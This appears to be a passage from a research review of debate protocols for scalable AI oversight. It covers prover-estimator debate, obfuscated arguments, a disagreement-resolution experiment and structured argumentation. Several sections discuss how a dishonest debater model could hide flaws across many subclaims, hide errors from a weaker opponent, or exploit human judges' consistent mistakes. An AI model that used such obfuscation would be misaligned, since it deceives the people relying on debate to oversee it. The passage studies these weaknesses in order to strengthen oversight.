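Suppose Alice's claim depends on four subclaims all being true. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob knows the claim is false and gives it a probability of 0. If he then gave each subclaim an independent 75% chance of being true, all four would be true about 32% of the time, which contradicts his earlier 0. Alice would profit if she had said that 0 was too low. Bob can keep his estimates consistent by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

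Alice then has to choose a subclaim, which Bob rates at 75%. If she says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says 75% is too high. Bob has therefore answered an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw.

Now suppose all four subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob lies by giving the same estimates. Alice can pick any subclaim, say that 75% is too low, and gain 0.25. A debater therefore scores higher by being honest than by obfuscating, but only by 0.25. With 100 subclaims, Bob could spread the same doubt across all of them by rating each at 99%, and the advantage of honesty would shrink to 0.01. The judge would need very many debates to detect that difference.

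This is why the protocol needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the claim has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong as a result. For example, ρ is 100 for a claim that depends on 100 subclaims all being true. Suppose exactly one subclaim is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each subclaim then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false.

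Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence are more stable. In an example based on one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a drug counts as working if most studies find that it does, and 8 of 12 do. At least two of those eight must be wrong to remove the majority. If a random two are wrong, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies found that the drug works.

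If the assumption holds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the claim is split, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing.** For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and keeps her average reward close to zero on the questions she answers wrongly. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

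Together, these results mean that if training works as the theory assumes, Alice should end up answering nearly all questions correctly. Where Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones, because it can't tell them apart. Buhl and colleagues point out that this is safe but not very useful if it happens for many of the questions we care about.

The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρᵈ. Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten subclaims, then splits each part into ten twice more, so that the argument has 1,000 parts. If ρ is 2, about 8 debates are needed. If ρ is 10, as when every part has to be true, about 1,000 are needed, which is no better than picking parts at random until one turns out to be false. Alice also has to keep the number of subclaims per round small, because the part of Bob's computation that depends on it grows from 128 units for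 two subclaims to more than ten billion for ten.

In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other researchers, Barnes objected that the stability assumption excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must be correct. She didn't think the result should much change how serious anyone thinks obfuscated arguments are, because the difficulty had always been to accept good long arguments while rejecting bad ones. Irving agreed. She was commenting on an earlier definition of stability, and three new co-authors found and corrected an error in it in 2026. Under the corrected definition, such arguments are possible but resource-intensive, as the example with 1,000 parts shows, so most of her objection still applies.

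Independent evidence can also be hard to recognise. If the same faulty device records low readings from ten sensors, they amount to one piece of evidence, even though they look like ten. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell that the readings aren't independent.

The proof has another gap that matters for training. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him, using steps that require correct answers nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the construction can't be carried out, but hope that ordinary training will find a similar strategy. They leave experiments with language models to future work. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a stronger model, she may be able to hide a flaw from him. And since human judgement decides the last round, Alice could exploit errors that people make consistently.

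### Looking for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models instead try to settle their disagreement before the judge gets involved. At each turn, both read the other's argument and identify the crux, which Jiang and colleagues define as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion. In the bridge debate, the crux might be whether sensor 3 was in calibration when it took its reading. Each model then either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

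The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small and now old. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for all five turns, while in double consultancy each explained its answer separately. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Overall (%) |
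|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The reported gain of 12.9 percentage points is disagreement resolution's improvement over debate. Debate is a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by choosing at random. The gain over double consultancy is only 5.1 points, and with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution did worse. Overall, a judge who knew which model was usually better could have scored slightly higher by always trusting it.

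The judge also had little effect on accuracy, which depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the right answer. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues examined. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before it talked to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy after their discussion was 38.6%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may overburden the judge, but that can't explain much of the drop if the judge simply accepts what the models agree on. It is more likely that Claude often gave up a correct answer.

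With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about three points worse for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate. Weak judges who can't follow the arguments may do best to accept the models' consensus, but then they can't tell when the models agree on something false.

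Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. This limitation is more serious for AI safety than for answering exam questions, because debate is meant to supervise systems that might do neither. Their protocol is also closer to having copies of a model revise their answers together than to debate before a judge. Their work still suggests that forcing models to defend a wrong answer can do harm, which may help explain why Elasky and colleagues, who let the critic agree, found larger benefits from debate than Kenton and colleagues did.

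### How close these protocols come to structured frameworks

All three protocols break arguments into parts, as ASPIC+ does, but they differ in what an opponent can challenge and in how the parts determine the result.

| Method | What the participants state | What an opponent can challenge | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ | premises, rules and claims | ordinary premises, and the conclusions and use of defeasible rules | a semantics applied to all the arguments |
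| Recursive debate | a claim and two to four supporting claims | a supporting claim, or how the claims fit together | the judge's verdict on the last round |
| Prover-estimator debate | a claim and its subclaims | nothing directly, since Bob gives only probabilities | rewards for errors in Bob's probabilities |
| Disagreement resolution | arguments in ordinary prose | a premise, an inference step or a subquestion | the models' agreement or, failing that, the judge |

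Recursive debate is the closest protocol to structured argumentation. An objection to a supporting claim is like an undermining attack, and an objection to how the claims fit together is like an undercutting attack. In the bridge debate, B1 would be the second kind of objection. Debater A would challenge it, and the next round would be about whether sensor 3 was out of calibration. But the last round decides the whole debate. If Debater B had another good objection to A1, such as a report of a cracked girder, it would not affect the verdict. Under the grounded semantics, that objection would also need an answer before A1 could be accepted.

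Prover-estimator debate has the most precise link between a claim and its parts, because a fixed procedure works out whether the claim is true given the subclaims. That procedure acts as a strict rule. But the protocol has no attacks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they would like to fix its lack of arguments and counterarguments. They also suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. This division resembles the distinction between strict and defeasible rules. It would also deal with some arguments that the stability assumption handles badly, since a computer can check a proof with thousands of steps.

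These protocols avoid much of the work of formalisation because the debaters break down their own arguments in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them afterwards. But because the arguments stay in ordinary language, no program can check whether two statements conflict or whether a word has changed meaning between rounds.

None of the studies discussed here varies only the format of the arguments in a judged debate. Barnes and colleagues changed many things at once and didn't measure accuracy under each set of rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* required debaters to follow a single coherent line of argument, which is close to imposing a format, but this applied to every debate and consultancy. Jiang and colleagues changed the models' goal and let them switch sides, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from looking for a crux. They could have found out by asking opponents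 with fixed positions to name the crux at each turn, or by letting the models cooperate in free prose without naming one.

Researchers could extend the two-format comparison suggested earlier for the bridge debate to live debates, keeping the debaters, goals, questions and word limit the same in both formats. In one format, debaters would have to list their premises and say which premise they are attacking. Some debates should contain an obfuscated argument, because a list of 100 plausible premises could make a judge more confident in a false claim. The researchers would also need to train debaters under each format, because even if a format helps judges with today's debaters, debaters trained under it might learn to hide errors where it doesn't require them to show their reasoning.
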